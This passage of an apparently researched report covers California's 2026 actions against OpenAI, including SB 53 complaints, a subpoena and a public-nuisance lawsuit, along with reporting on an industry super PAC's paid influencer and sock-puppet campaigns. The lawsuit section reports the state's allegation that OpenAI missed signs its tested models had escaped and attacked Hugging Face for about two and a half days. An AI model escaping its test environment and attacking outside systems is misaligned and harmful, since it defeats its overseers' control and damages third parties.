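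Three weeks before this complaint, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune reported in August that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and monitoring during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems. In 2025, it had instead asked the state to count other safety agreements as compliance with its rules. The new proposal addressed a gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed, but even a stricter law would depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

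### The attorney general's separate case

By early December 2026, Rob Bonta had taken no publicly known action against OpenAI over either of the Midas Project's complaints. His office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so its silence doesn't mean that it had rejected the allegations.

His office did serve OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, as part of a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, one of the company's security incidents. In its announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, which could include SB 53.

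The lawsuit that followed on 16 November rests on different laws and is not about missing risk tiers. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes for those two claims but not SB 53, and names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants. SB 53 could still become relevant, because California's courts can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition.

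The state makes an argument much like Johnston's, alleging that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. But it relies on different facts. It says that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when that company told it. The attack lasted about two and a half days. If the state proves all this, it will have shown that OpenAI broke its safety promises, but a court could reach that conclusion without deciding anything about GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra's system card.

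OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes that, complaining that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself complained about unanswered subpoenas, but those went to nonprofits outside its dispute with Musk, whereas Bonta is investigating OpenAI's own conduct.

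### The inquiry into Leading the Future

Johnston's other work in 2026 concerned hidden political advertising. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) examined posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a federal bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston found suspicious similarities between the posts and took them as a hint of a coordinated campaign. Similar wording is a good reason to look for a common source, but it can't establish that anyone paid for the posts, because people also copy one another.

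He and Lorenz found more direct evidence about Build American AI. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes the group as the nonprofit advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

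In spring 2026, according to Obsolete, Johnston caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists". A week later, Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign for Build American AI, had explained the campaign's purpose to her. Lorenz's report is much stronger evidence than similar wording because it identifies a client, an agency and a price.

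The Tech Oversight Project condemned the campaign in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) for failing to disclose the payments and for courting influencers with left-of-centre audiences. It had published the OpenAI Files with Johnston the year before, so it was also supporting a former partner.

In June, Johnston and Lorenz published a more serious accusation in Lorenz's newsletter, User Mag, about sock puppets, which are accounts run under false identities. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* summarises the finding as "Leading the Future funded sock puppet accounts to push false-flag calls for violence". "False-flag" here means that the accounts would have posed as opponents of AI and called for violence to make the real opponents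 look dangerous.

This summary combines several claims that need different evidence. Payment records or testimony from a contractor could connect the accounts to Leading the Future's money, but they would not show that anyone at the super PAC ordered or approved the calls for violence. A political group can hire a contractor without reading every post, and Build American AI's influencer campaign, for example, had an agency between the group and the people posting. Proving that Leading the Future wanted to frame its critics as violent would require its instructions to whoever ran the accounts, or evidence that it knew about the posts and kept paying.

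The connection to OpenAI is even weaker. The Tech Oversight Project calls Leading the Future a super PAC "funded by OpenAI and Palantir", but the known money linked to OpenAI came from Brockman and his wife. OpenAI said in June that his involvement had been "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company". The distinction matters legally, but voters may reasonably care less about it when the donor is the company's president.

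When OpenAI issued the subpoenas in 2025, it suspected that its critics were fronts for a hidden funder. In 2026 one of those critics, Johnston, made the same kind of accusation about a fund that OpenAI's president supported. Both had a motive to look for such a connection. But the reporting on Build American AI identified payments, while OpenAI has never published evidence that Musk paid any of the groups it subpoenaed.

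### Brockman's donations

Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million. The New York Times reported on 30 September 2026 that they had given $25 million and would not give the rest (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

He had told colleagues much the same in a Slack message in June, writing that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company". He said he had "no plans to donate more at this time", which is less final than the later reports suggest. He did not disown the group's aims or ask for his money back.

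The message dates from the same month as the report on sock puppets, which is only weak evidence that Johnston and Lorenz changed Brockman's mind. Leading the Future was becoming unpopular for many reasons. It had spent tens of millions of dollars on primary elections while the public was turning against AI and data centres. In July WIRED reported that OpenAI employees had given more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. About 100 Democratic campaign workers later urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. Brockman said the controversy had become a distraction for OpenAI's staff, and the reporting on paid influencers and false accounts probably added to it.

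### Whether the subpoenas silenced the two groups

The Midas Project continued to criticize OpenAI after the subpoenas. Within six months of receiving his, Johnston accused OpenAI of breaking a state law. He then published investigations of a political network that OpenAI's president had helped fund, and in September he again accused the company of breaking a state law.

There is less evidence about Encode in 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. Calvin, whose private messages OpenAI had demanded the previous summer, publicly rejected the company's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex within days of the model's release.

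The subpoenas may have affected how the Midas Project worked. The complaints under SB 53 required little more than comparing OpenAI's published documents, so they put far fewer people at risk than the confidential conversations behind the OpenAI Files. But the new law is enough to explain the change of method, and no public evidence shows whether former employees became less willing to talk to the group.
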